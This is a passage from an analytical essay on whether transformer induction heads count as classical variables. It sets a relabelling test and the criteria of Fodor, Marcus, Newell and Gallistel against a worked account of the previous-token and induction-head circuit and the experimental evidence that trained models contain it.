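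| Query token | Key "cat" | Key "dog" | Key "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | a + b | b | b |
| "dog" | b | a + b | b |
| "sat" | b | b | a + b |

For any vocabulary, then,

M = aI + bJ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J is the matrix of all ones. Every table of this form passes, because a relabelling turns matches into matches and mismatches into mismatches.

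The same algebra is well known from networks that process sets. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved that a layer treats the members of a set alike only if its weights have this form. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) proves it by swapping pairs of members. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) derives it by splitting a list of numbers into its average and the deviations from that average. A layer that treats all members alike can only multiply the average by one number and the deviations by another, which again leaves two free numbers.

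The softmax then removes b. Suppose the head can attend to n positions, and m of them contain the token that the query is looking for. Each match contributes e^(a+b), which is e^a × e^b, and each mismatch contributes e^b. The factor e^b appears in every term, so it cancels:

weight on each match = e^a / (m e^a + n − m)

With one match among 100 positions, the match gets a weight of 0.01 when a is 0, 0.60 when a is 5 and 0.996 when a is 10. A negative a gives a match less weight than a non-match. Apart from position, heads that pass the test can therefore differ only in how much more or less weight they give to matches.

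By a similar argument about what the head copies, the table that maps the attended token to output scores must also be a multiple of I plus a multiple of J. The J part adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't affect the prediction.

Real heads cannot match tokens in exactly this way. If keys have D entries, at most D rows of the score table can be linearly independent, but when a is not zero, aI + bJ has at least V − 1 independent rows. A head with 64-entry keys and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can therefore only approximate aI + bJ, using nearly perpendicular keys, and some pairs of tokens will interfere with each other more than others. We therefore have to ask how far a trained head that matches tokens departs from the ideal.

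Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, arrived at the aI term while trying to improve learning. They trained models on tasks such as judging whether two symbols are the same, or working out what a short program prints, and then tested them with symbols or variable names that had never appeared in training. The useful information is which positions contain the same symbol, and relabelling the symbols doesn't change this. To make this information easier for a head to use, they added aI to the product of its query and key matrices, where a is a learned number. They also added a similar term to the matrices that control copying. Together, the changes cut the training data needed by about a factor of ten.

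Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that a transformer without these additions can learn to classify unseen symbols by their relations, given enough varied examples. Networks without attention, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, cannot learn this from any amount of data. The transformer proof assumes a very wide one-layer model in which only the final layer learns. It therefore shows that a transformer can in principle learn to be sensitive to sameness, but gives little indication of how a commercial model does so.

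### Three kinds of operation

The derivation sorts operations by the information about tokens that they use. Some never inspect the tokens, some check only whether two tokens are the same, and some depend on which token they are given. Only the last kind fails the test for content independence.

| Operation | Method of lookup | What it uses about the tokens | Relabelling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend one position back | Position | Nothing | Passes |
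| Attend to an earlier copy of the current token | Matching | Whether two tokens are the same | Passes |
| Attend to "Paris" wherever it appears | Matching | Which token it is | Fails |
| Read a number and go back that many places | Position | Which token it is | Fails |

An operation can pass or fail the test for content-independence whether it finds items by position or by matching. The positional head from the number puzzle (last row) fails because swapping "2" with "3" makes it attend to a different position.

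Some operations pass for certain swaps and fail for others. A head that matches repeated names but not repeated punctuation would pass if we swapped "Alice" with "Maria" and fail if we swapped "Alice" with a comma. We can therefore define an operation's degree of content-independence by the range of swaps for which it passes.

### Where the test and Shea's definition diverge

The relabelling test concerns only what an operation does, whereas Shea's definition also concerns why the result is right. An operation can therefore pass the test without being faithful to content. For example, someone who always infers p from "if p then q" and q treats every subject alike, and so passes the test, but is often wrong.

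An operation can also pass the relabelling test but be right only because of its subject matter. When Huang and colleagues gave their model English in a substitution cipher, a small network trained to read the model's internal activity recovered the key with 99.6 per cent precision by the end of the text. A model of this kind can learn that whichever symbol stands for "q" usually comes before the one that stands for "u". This rule still works however the symbols are relabelled, but it is reliable only because the text is English.

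Long addition is the opposite case, because its routine is the same for all numbers but it fails the swap test. If we swap the digits 3 and 5, the sum 3 + 4 becomes 5 + 4. To pass the test, the answer would have to remain 7, but the correct answer is 9. Adding each column relies on a memorised table of digit sums, so the result depends on which digits are in the column. Shea places arithmetic towards the content-general end of his scale but not at the very end, because its steps are right only when the symbols represent quantities.

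Shea's game-playing memory fails the strict test too. Two screens that differ by a few pixels are close together, but an arbitrary relabelling could swap one of them with a screen from another part of the game. The comparison is unaffected only by relabellings that preserve similarity, such as rotating all the vectors together, which leaves every dot product unchanged.

Shea distinguishes representations whose degree of similarity matters from symbols, for which it matters only whether two are the same. The names "Pam" and "Sam" look alike, but their resemblance doesn't affect whom they refer to. Under the strict test, tokens count as symbols, so a head fails if it gives "cats" a partial match in a search for "cat", even if it measures similarity the same way for every pair of words.

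## What do classical theories of variables require?

On Shea's view, an operation can treat all contents alike without using a variable. To tell whether a circuit uses one, we need to know what else a variable requires. Classical theorists gave different answers because they were explaining different things. Fodor and Pylyshyn were explaining inference, Gary Marcus how people extend a rule to words they have never heard, and C. R. Gallistel and Adam King how an ant finds its way home.

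### Operations that apply to a form

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical model of the mind by two claims: complex mental representations have parts that contribute to the meaning of the whole, and mental processes respond to this structure. A process that works on one representation therefore works on any other of the same form.

Their simplest example is a machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, where "&" means "and", the machine writes P. Given A&B, it writes A, and given (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F), where "∨" means "or", it writes (A∨B∨C). The connectionist alternative is a network with one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", connected so that the first excites the second. The labels look like the expressions on the tape, but activation would spread in the same way without them.

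In such a network, the step from A&B to A is independent of the step from C&D to C, and each needs its own connection. A designer could therefore build a mind that infers "John went shopping" from "John and Mary went shopping" but not from "John, Mary and Susan went shopping". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that human reasoning doesn't have gaps like this. The tape machine doesn't have them either, because it handles every case with one operation.

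In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues summarise the second claim as saying that processes can work on form while ignoring semantic content. The tape machine's operation depends on neither the meaning nor the identity of the expression to the left of "&". It passes the relabelling test for any swap among A, B, C and D, but fails if we swap "&" with "∨", because it then finds no "&" and writes nothing. Even this standard example of a structure-sensitive process has to recognise one particular symbol before it can copy whatever stands beside it.

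The letters P and Q appear in our description of the machine, but Fodor and Pylyshyn don't require the machine to store them. They say that engineers can hard-wire a classical machine's entire program. The machine must explicitly represent only its data, the expressions on the tape. Their theory therefore requires operations that apply uniformly to all expressions of a given form, and representations whose parts those operations can access. It doesn't require a stored variable x that stands for A at one moment and C at the next.

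### Rules that cover untrained cases

Marcus, a psychologist, addressed variables directly in *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001). Its chapter *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) concentrates on rules that apply to every member of a class and give each input its own output. The simplest is copying, f(x) = x, and another is adding "-ing" to any English verb. Marcus chose such rules because every new input needs a new output, which can't be found by remembering an old one.

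People who see that 1010 leads to 1010, 0100 to 0100, 1110 to 1110 and 0000 to 0000 say that 1111 leads to 1111. Marcus trained a multilayer perceptron, a network that passes activity forward through layers of units, on inputs that all ended in 0. When given 1111, the network generally output 1110.

This happens because backpropagation, the usual method of training such networks, changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that the connection comes from. The last input unit was always at 0 during training, so its weights never changed, and what the other three units learned about copying did not carry over to it. Marcus points out that the network's answer was mathematically sound, since a final 1 had never occurred in the training data, though people give a different answer.

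He found the same failure with words. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", a network with a separate unit for each word didn't continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket". The induction rule would, because "blicket" followed the earlier "a". Seven-month-old infants can do something comparable. Marcus and his colleagues played them two minutes of artificial sentences that followed one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then sentences made entirely of new words. The infants looked longer when the new sentences broke the pattern, as "wo fe fe" does.

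Marcus doesn't think all human learning generalises so freely. In an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan, people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while receiving distorted feedback at one or two locations. They adjusted most at those locations and progressively less further away. He also accepts that neural networks can represent rules. A single input unit connected to a single output unit copies any number if the connection's weight is 1 and doubles it if the weight is 2. He objects to networks that use many units for each variable and adjust each connection separately. The later proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues about fully connected networks and unseen symbols is consistent with this objection.

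Marcus also says that looking something up in a table doesn't count as applying a rule to a variable. His example is a table that stores the answer for each input. If it pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel, it has no entry for 5. Ordinary computers depend on a different kind of table, which records the current value of each variable. His example doesn't cover that kind, so a mechanism such as an attention head isn't disqualified merely because it works by lookup.

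### Ways to hold a value

Marcus lists five abilities that a system needs to generalise in this way. It has to distinguish variables from instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply its operations to arbitrary instances, and extract relations from examples. The last ability concerns how a system acquires a rule and isn't needed for having variables, since a programmer's variables are still variables even though the computer didn't learn them.

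The network with one connection has all five abilities. Its units are the variables, their activity levels are the instances, and the connection's weight is the relation. It needs neither names nor addresses, because a fixed wire leads from x to y. But it is very limited, since it isn't obvious how such a network could join a verb to a suffix. Marcus therefore compares several other ways to record a binding, such as that of John to the role of agent in a sentence.

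| Scheme | How it records that John is the agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive coding | One unit stands for "John is the agent" | A new name has no unit |
| Tensor product | The system multiplies a vector for "John" by a vector for "agent" | Marcus doubts that it can handle nested structures |
| Temporal synchrony | Units for "John" and "agent" fire in step | The brain can probably keep fewer than ten rhythms apart |
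| Register | A store reserved for the agent takes on the state for "John" | Its form in the brain is a conjecture |

With 128 names and 4 roles, conjunctive coding needs 512 units, one for each name-role pair. A tensor product uses the same units for all pairs, so a new name needs only a new vector. For example, if "John" is (1, 1, 0) and "agent" is (0, 1, 1), multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other represents the pair as a three-by-three grid with four 1s.

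Marcus favours registers, which keep a value after the input has gone and can change it in a single step. He borrows an example from Jackendoff and Mataric, in which a driver who usually parks in lot L parks in lot E one morning. That evening the driver may head for L if inattentive, but will go to E after stopping to think. Parking in E once has replaced the value of "where my car is", despite the well-trained association with L.

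Registers only store values, and Marcus distinguishes them from instructions such as "copy" and "compare", which manipulate those values. He suspects that the brain has a stock of instructions that work on every value a register can hold. The other schemes in the table, such as tensor products and synchronised units, represent bindings but likewise need further machinery to use them.

In *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) restate Marcus's demand as three conditions. The definition of an operation must not depend on the variable's current value, the operation must make the same structural change whatever that value is, and the system must be able to recover the value from the result. They propose shifting the bits of the value and combining them with the bits of the role by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose the role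 is 1011, the value is 0110, and the shift moves every bit one place to the left, with the first bit going to the end. The value becomes 1100, and XOR with the role gives 0111. Applying XOR with 1011 again gives 1100, and reversing the shift recovers the original value, 0110.

The first condition holds because the same two steps work for every value. Chuma and colleagues say it holds because this operation is linear, but the operation isn't linear, since combining two bindings to the same role by XOR cancels the role. In this example, the role retrieves the value even if the two have nothing in common, and the system doesn't search a memory or go to an address.

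### Access to something stored elsewhere

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, held that the important fact about a symbol is that it gives a system access to something else. He and Herbert Simon called this relation designation in a 1976 passage reproduced in *Lecture 2 Quotes*, course notes from Rutgers University. By their definition, an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.

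Newell and Simon traced the idea to list processing, a programming technique from 1956. Each cell of a list contains an item and the address of the next cell. Suppose cell 12 contains "Okafor" and the number 40, and cell 40 contains "Baptiste" and the number 7. A program that starts at cell 12 uses the number 40 to find the second cell and the number 7 to find the third. It can find the whole list this way, even though the cells are scattered through memory.

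They described the address as "a clear physical realization of a designating symbol", which leaves room for other realizations. Their definition leaves out how the system gets from the expression to the object, so in the staff directory, "Baptiste" designates extension 305 just as well as the row number does. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell called the physical symbol system the most fundamental contribution of computer science and artificial intelligence to cognitive science so far. But he treated it as a hypothesis that symbols in this sense include the ones people use every day.

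Gallistel and King argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) that animals need a memory that they can write to and read from, and that stores information under addresses. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, gives dead reckoning as the simplest evidence. An ant that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north is 5 metres from its nest. If it then walks 3 metres west, it is 4 metres due north of the nest.

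To keep track of the ant's position relative to home, its brain has to add each new movement to the sum of the earlier ones, so it must store that sum in a form it can add to. The stored sum also must not shrink over time, or the brain would represent the ant as getting closer to home while the ant sat still.

In Gallistel's scheme, the brain writes the result of each computation back to memory, where later computations can use it. This lets a system chain together any number of operations. An address gives access to the stored information, and Gallistel compares the address to the parts of a gene that control when a cell reads the rest of the gene.

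Addresses also make indirection possible. Suppose a procedure adds each movement to the total in the cell whose address is in cell 3. If cell 3 contains 20, the procedure updates the total in cell 20, which might be the distance from the nest. If cell 3 contains 21, the same procedure updates the distance from a food source. But if x and y both point to the same cell, overwriting that cell changes both, so a program must redirect x's pointer to change only x.

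### Finding x when its value could be anything

The clearest argument that variables need addresses comes from *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), which describes a neural network with a separate memory that it can learn to read and write. Graves and colleagues note that a program for f(x, y) = x × y has to work whatever x and y are. The program can store the two values at different addresses, fetch them and multiply them. Because the values are arbitrary, they can't guide the search, so Graves and colleagues conclude that a program finds such variables by location and not by content.

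A search by value would fail because the program would need x's value, say 7, before it could look up x. It would also fail if y were 7, because the search would match both variables.

Graves and colleagues then concede that content-based addressing is "strictly more general", because the content of a memory cell can include its location. It can also include a name. If one row contains "x, 7" and another contains "y, 7", a search for "x" finds the first row by matching the name, even though the values are identical.

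However, the match in their design depends partly on the value, which it should ignore. The network compares its cue with the whole row by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose the first two entries of a row give the name, (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for y, and the third gives the value. The cue for x is (1, 0, 0). If x is 3, its row is (1, 0, 3) and the similarity is 0.32, but if x is 12, the similarity is only 0.08. The row for y scores 0 in both cases. After a softmax with a score scale of 10, the row for x gets 96 per cent of the weight when x is 3 but only 70 per cent when x is 12. An attention head can avoid this problem by computing its key from the name alone and its value vector from the number.

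Graves and colleagues found in their experiments that built-in location-based addressing was essential for some forms of generalisation, so they used both methods. The network could find a row by content and then shift its focus to the next row, as the induction rule also requires. Their finding concerns what this network could learn in practice, so it doesn't contradict the concession that a search by content can serve as an address.

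### Classical systems also search by content

Ordinary programming languages rely on such searches. A symbol table pairs each variable's name with its value or with the address where the value is stored. When an interpreter reaches the expression x × y, it looks for the entries named "x" and "y". Many interpreters speed this up by computing a likely position from the name, but they still compare names to confirm they have the right entry. A compiler can do the search in advance and leave only addresses in the finished program. Interpreted and compiled programs both use variables, so we can't tell whether something is a variable by whether it is found by name or by address.

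Production systems, a classical type of model built from if-then rules, use matching to create bindings in the first place. Take this rule:

If x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z.

Suppose the system's memory contains "Ruth is a parent of Omar", "Omar is a parent of Lena" and "Ivan is a parent of Tess". The first condition matches "Ruth is a parent of Omar", which binds x to Ruth and y to Omar. The second condition can then match only a fact that begins with Omar, so it matches "Omar is a parent of Lena". The system binds z to Lena and adds that Ruth is a grandparent of Lena. The rule works for any family because it depends only on the relation "is a parent of" and on whether two names are the same.

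In this example, the value of y is the cue for finding z. This is allowed because the cue has to be independent only of the value it retrieves. Omar leads to Lena because of the stored fact, and if Pavel replaced Lena in that fact, Omar would lead to Pavel. Likewise, looking up "Baptiste" in the directory gives extension 305 today and would give 412 if her number changed tomorrow. A search for "305" would then no longer find her.

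Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't treat content-based retrieval as a threat either. They list the objection that people recognise one face among thousands, while a conventional computer would have to search its memory item by item. They generally reply to such objections that the criticised features either aren't essential to classical models or belong to how current computers implement them. Classical architecture allows many symbolic processes to run in parallel, and which rule applies can depend on continuously varying quantities. Searching by content, even in a graded way, is therefore compatible with the classical view.

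### Do brains need addresses?

Gallistel and King's critics have mostly accepted that animals carry information forward in time, but have disputed what kind of memory does this. In his review *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that many cognitive functions need a read/write memory, but not that it must be digital. He also rejects the claim that neuroscience has no room for such a memory. He notes that Gallistel and King themselves admit that circulating neural activity or connection strengths could provide one, and he finds their reasons for setting these options aside unconvincing. They suggested that molecules such as RNA might store memories instead, but Piccinini replies that scientists tested that theory around the 1950s and gave it up for lack of evidence.

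He adds that digital computers, which bind variables without difficulty, are a very specialised kind of neural network. This shows that networks of simple units can bind variables, but not that brains have the right wiring to do so. Gallistel complains that nobody has explained how changes in synapses could store something like the length of an interval in a form that later computations can use.

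In *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, Nagle, Stevensen and Ball challenge the need for addresses with a model of western scrub jays, birds that hide thousands of food items and later retrieve them. In the laboratory, jays choose the right trays to dig in, and they avoid perishable food even when they learned that it was perishable only after hiding it. The model uses a correlation matrix memory, a grid of counters that links input patterns to output patterns. It stores a pair of patterns by adding 1 to every counter where an active input meets an active output.

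For example, let tray A have the features (1, 1, 0, 0) and contain worms, coded (1, 0), and let tray B have the features (0, 0, 1, 1) and contain nuts, coded (0, 1). Presenting tray A's features produces (2, 0), which a threshold turns into the code for worms. A tray with one feature from each, (1, 0, 1, 0), produces the blend (1, 1). Nagle and colleagues regard blending as an advantage because it lets an animal use imprecise information. They report that their model chooses caches appropriately but don't give accuracy figures.

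The model had not yet covered jays that update their beliefs after burying food, which is the harder case for an associative memory. Suppose somebody replaces the worms in tray A with nuts. Storing the new pair by the same rule makes tray A produce (2, 2), so the old value remains as strong as the new one. To reassign the value, the system would need some way to erase or override the old one. The model therefore supports the view that choosing a cache doesn't require addresses, but it doesn't explain how a jay replaces one stored fact with another.

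Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, took the opposite approach and built pointers out of simulated neurons. In their model, small patches of the prefrontal cortex, called stripes, hold information in working memory. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, act as gates that control when each stripe takes in or releases information. When the model reads "Bob ate steak", it might store "ate" in filler stripe 2 and record that location in a separate stripe for the verb. To answer a question about the verb, it uses the location in the verb stripe to open the gate of filler stripe 2 and release "ate".

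The task used ten words, any of which could be the agent, the verb or the patient (the thing acted on), so there were 1,000 possible sentences. Kriete and colleagues trained their networks on 200 of these and tested them on new sentences in three ways. The easiest test used new combinations of words that had each appeared in all three roles. Another used pairs of words, such as "knife" and "tire", that had never occurred in the same training sentence. In the hardest, the patient was one of two words that had never been the patient in training.

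| Network | New combinations | Words never seen together | Words in a new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Stripes without output gates | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Stripes with output gates | Good | Good | Poor |
| Stripes with gates and pointers | Good | Good | Good |

Without output gates, all the stored words influenced the answer at once, so the network learned which words happened to occur together. Gates fixed this by releasing one word at a time. Gates didn't help with words in new roles, because the stripes that stored patients had never learned to encode the two words missing from that role. In the network with pointers, the patient stripe only had to store a location, and the filler stripes had already learned to encode the words from their other roles.

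This is less than Marcus asked for, since "blicket" was new to his network in every role. Kriete and colleagues say that their model can point only to locations it has some experience of using, that those locations can hold only information they have learned to represent, and that its pointers can't be nested to arbitrary depth. They also built in the overall wiring and the code for locations, and they told the network each word's role. They suggest that the limited flexibility may be a merit because human flexibility is limited too, but they left comparing the model with human developmental data for later work.

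The experiment shows the benefit of separating a role from the word that fills it, but not that the separation requires an address. A memory that stored "patient" as a key and "steak" as a value would also separate the two, and none of the three rival networks could look up a word by matching its role.

### Five requirements

The following requirements together cover the classical accounts of variables, though no single theorist states all of them. A system can meet some of them only in part. They don't specify whether the system finds a variable's value by content or by location.

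1. Uniformity over instances. The same procedure runs for every item that the variable can take, including items that training never paired with it. This is the demand that Fodor and Pylyshyn share with Marcus, and it is the only one of the five that the relabelling test addresses.
2. A cue independent of the value. Whatever leads to the value, whether a name, a role, an address or a fixed wire, still leads to it after the value changes.
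3. Reassignment. The system can give the variable a new value without retraining, as the driver does on parking in lot E, and the old value then stops affecting the result.
4. The same value in two variables at once. If x and y are both 7, the system can still tell them apart, and changing x to 8 leaves y at 7.
5. Availability to further operations. Other operations can read the value and use it, and their results can serve as inputs to later steps, as the ant's running total does.

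## Which steps of the induction circuit match content, and which ignore it?

To check the induction circuit against these requirements, we first classify what each part does with tokens. Each of the circuit's two attention heads selects a position to read and copies information from it, which makes four steps.

### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and represents each as a one-hot vector. It has read D A B C A. Since B followed the earlier A, the circuit should predict B.

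The previous-token head runs in the earlier layer. From every position, it attends one position back and copies the previous token into a separate subspace of the current position's residual stream. Position 3 then contains both its own token, B, and the token before it, A.

The induction head runs in a later layer. At position 5, its query is the current token, A, and its keys are the previous tokens recorded at each position. Suppose a match scores 8 and a mismatch scores 0.

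| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | B | A | 8 | 0.9987 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.0003 |

The weight on position 3 is e^8 / (e^8 + 4), or about 0.999. Each value vector holds the token at its own position, so the head's output is almost entirely B, and the model raises the probability of B.

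Swapping A with C and B with D throughout changes the text to B C D A C. The current token is now C, and position 3 is again the only one with a matching record. The scores are still 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and the weights are unchanged, but the head now returns D. D is the new name for B, so the circuit passes the relabelling test.

### What each step uses about the tokens

The previous-token head selects by position, so it attends to the same place whether the token there is D or A. Its copy must still identify that token, or the later match would fail. The head ignores content only in that it applies the same procedure to every token.

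The induction circuit searches by content only when the induction head's QK circuit compares the current token with the recorded ones to determine where the head attends. The head's OV circuit then copies whatever token is at the matching position.

| Step | Method | What it uses about the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head selects | Goes one position back | Nothing |
| Previous-token head copies | Records the token it finds | Which token it is, by the same procedure for all |
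| Induction head selects | Matches the current token with the records | Whether two tokens are the same |
| Induction head copies | Raises the probability of the token it finds | Which token it is, by the same procedure for all |

All four steps pass the relabelling test in this idealised circuit, so an operation can search by content and still work the same way whatever that content is.

The steps also explain why Olsson and colleagues can describe the induction head both as searching for the current token and as ignoring the content of the tokens it attends to. The head searches by the content of A but attends to B, whose identity affects what the head outputs but not where it attends. If the text were D A D C A, the attention weights would be the same and the head would return D.

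A proof confirms that the two layers can divide the work this cleanly. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, write the induction head as a formula, where x(s) is the token vector at position s and L is the current position:

score(s) = x(L)ᵀ W x(s − 1)

output = sum of softmax(score)(s) × x(s)

A transformer with two layers and one head per layer can provably approximate the induction operation to any accuracy. In the construction, the first head's query and key matrices are zero, so it can't compare tokens. Its attention depends only on position, with a penalty of p subtracted from the score for each step back beyond the previous token. With p = 8, the previous token gets more than 0.9996 of the weight. The second head has no positional term and scores tokens only by the dot product. The approximation error shrinks like e^(−p) and doesn't grow with the length of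 the text.

However, W can be any matrix. If W is a multiple of the identity matrix, the head matches every token with itself equally strongly, as in the worked example. With another W, the same two-layer arrangement could match "cat" with "dog", or match some tokens and not others. So even if we know that a model has a previous-token head feeding an induction head, we can't tell from that alone whether the induction head matches all tokens in the same way.

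### When the token has occurred more than once

A rule for induction also has to cover the case where A has several earlier occurrences. The formula of Wang and colleagues gives every match the same weight. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives constructions for two other rules, which choose the most recent continuation and the most frequent one. In its example, A C A B D A C D C A, the earlier As are followed by C, B and C. Equal weighting therefore gives C about two thirds of the output and B one third, while both of the other rules predict C.

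The rules give different answers one position earlier, at the C in ninth place. The first earlier C was followed by A and the second by D. The most recent match therefore gives D. A and D are equally frequent, and the *Cookbook* breaks such ties alphabetically, which gives A. This tie-break fails the relabelling test, because if we swap A with D throughout the text, the answer should change to D, but the alphabetical rule still gives A. Choosing the most recent match passes because it uses only the positions of the matches.

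The most-frequent construction also uses a different mechanism. It keeps a separate count for each pair of symbols, so four symbols need 16 counters, and it treats each possible current symbol as a separate case. Except when counts tie, its answers pass the relabelling test even though it has no general procedure for comparing one token with another.

### Why the match needs a positional step first

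A simpler circuit, with a single head that matched the current token with earlier tokens, would return the wrong token. In D A B C A, the query A at position 5 would match positions 2 and 5, each with a weight of about 0.4998, so the head would return A instead of B. Ignoring position 5 wouldn't help, since position 2 also holds A.

The previous-token head fixes this by storing A's identity at the position that holds B. When A appears again, the induction head can match on A and attend to the position of B, the token the model needs to predict.

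This positional step has to happen in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues explain that without it, a head computes each attention score from only the current token and the token it might attend to. B's position would contain no information about the A before it, so the score could not depend on A.

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a bound on how large a one-layer transformer must be to solve the task. In their version, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The proof uses a communication game in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has a number i. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her ith bit. Since Alice doesn't know i, her message must be at least k bits long.

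Alice and Bob can write their information into one text. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is Alice's second bit, so a model that solves the induction task gives Bob his answer.

In a one-layer model, Alice can work out what her bits contribute to each head's output without knowing where Bob's question mark is, because the contribution from each position depends only on the token there, its position and the final question mark. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of their total unnormalised weight, and he adds the contributions from his own tokens. The message length is proportional to hmp, where h is the number of heads,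 m is the width of the model and p is the number of bits in each number it computes. Since k bits cannot fit into a shorter message, hmp must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

Alice's shortcut fails with two layers, because the first layer can copy Bob's question mark into the position that holds her second bit. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and numbers whose length grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* therefore restricts the impossibility result to single-layer transformers whose size doesn't keep pace with the text. A one-layer model could still succeed on a text that is short enough for its size. The proof also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so we can't use it to calculate the length at which a particular model would fail.

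Experiments give more direct support for the explanation. Olsson and colleagues built the positional shift into the model itself by changing the key at each position to

new key(j) = g × key(j) + (1 − g) × key(j − 1)

where each head learns its own g between 0 and 1. When g is 0, the key at B's position is simply A's key, and a single head can perform induction. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads or learned to use earlier text much better as the text went on. With the new keys, one-layer models did show that improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training.

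*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found the same division of labour in models trained on a deliberately simple matching task. Single-layer models failed the task. In two-layer models, heads in the first layer became previous-token heads and heads in the second became induction heads at the point in training when the error dropped. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough to match longer stretches of text, for sequences in which the next token depends on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

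### Evidence that trained language models contain the circuit

The repeated-random-token test measures prefix matching, which means attending to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, and copying, which means making that attended token more likely.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and removed individual heads in more than 50,000 tests. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text goes on, by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. They had also traced the mechanism through the weights of such models. Every induction head they examined used the records from an earlier head to find its match and had an OV circuit suited to copying.

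"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses positive eigenvalues to diagnose matching and copying. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, so positive eigenvalues mean that certain combinations of tokens reinforce themselves. A positive multiple of the identity matrix, which treats all tokens alike, has only positive eigenvalues, but so does a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2 and 12, which would match one token far more strongly than the others. The eigenvalue test is therefore good evidence that a head matches tokens, but much weaker evidence that it matches them equally.

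For larger models the evidence was mainly correlational. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, during the same period in which heads began to pass the random-token test. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their full-scale models, and they acknowledged that other kinds of heads that combine information across layers might form at the same time and account for part of the improvement. Their larger claim, that induction heads explain most in-context learning, could be false even if a model contains the circuit.

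Xu (2026, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*) has since removed heads from models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each test text was 256 tokens of random filler with a pair A B inserted and A repeated at the end. Removing a small group of heads, usually three to six, damaged performance much more than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers. But the three largest models scored only 1 to 5 per cent on this test before any heads were removed. A random guess among the 9,900 tokens used would be right about 0.01 per cent of the time, so the circuit clearly had an effect. Still, it seldom produced the right answer from one earlier example in random text.

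Another kind of experiment can show that the first head affects the output through the second. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer models to learn labels from examples in the text. The researchers blocked the first-layer heads' direct contributions to the output but preserved their effect on the second layer. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. Earlier in training, the first layer had contributed directly to the answers, so the heads' roles changed as the circuit formed.

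### Two definitions of an induction head

Researchers use "induction head" in two senses. The mechanistic definition refers to the second head in the circuit described above, which matches the current token with records from a previous-token head. The behavioural definition covers any head that shows prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, by any mechanism. The mechanistic definition comes from work on models with two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues adopted the behavioural one because they couldn't trace the weights of larger models.

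*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, warns against using evidence of a head's behaviour as evidence of its mechanism, or vice versa. A head with the two-head mechanism will pass the behavioural test, but passing the test doesn't show which mechanism a head uses. The two-head description is incomplete even for a two-layer model, since Redwood Research found in experiments that induction heads in such a model use many other paths through the network whose function is unclear. Some of these heads also match on more than one preceding token.

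In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second mechanism that reverses the order of the steps. In the sequence D A B C A, the first head matches the final A with the earlier A at position 2 and copies a code for that position rather than the token itself. The second head shifts this code forward by one and attends to position 3, which holds B.

| | First head selects by | First head copies | Second head selects by |
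|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token mechanism | Position | A token | Matching tokens |
| Position-copying mechanism | Matching tokens | A position | Position |

Both mechanisms give B, and both can pass the relabelling test, so we can't infer from a high behavioural score which head searches by content. The second mechanism requires the model to store positions in the residual stream, so it can't work in this form in models that use only rotary encoding.

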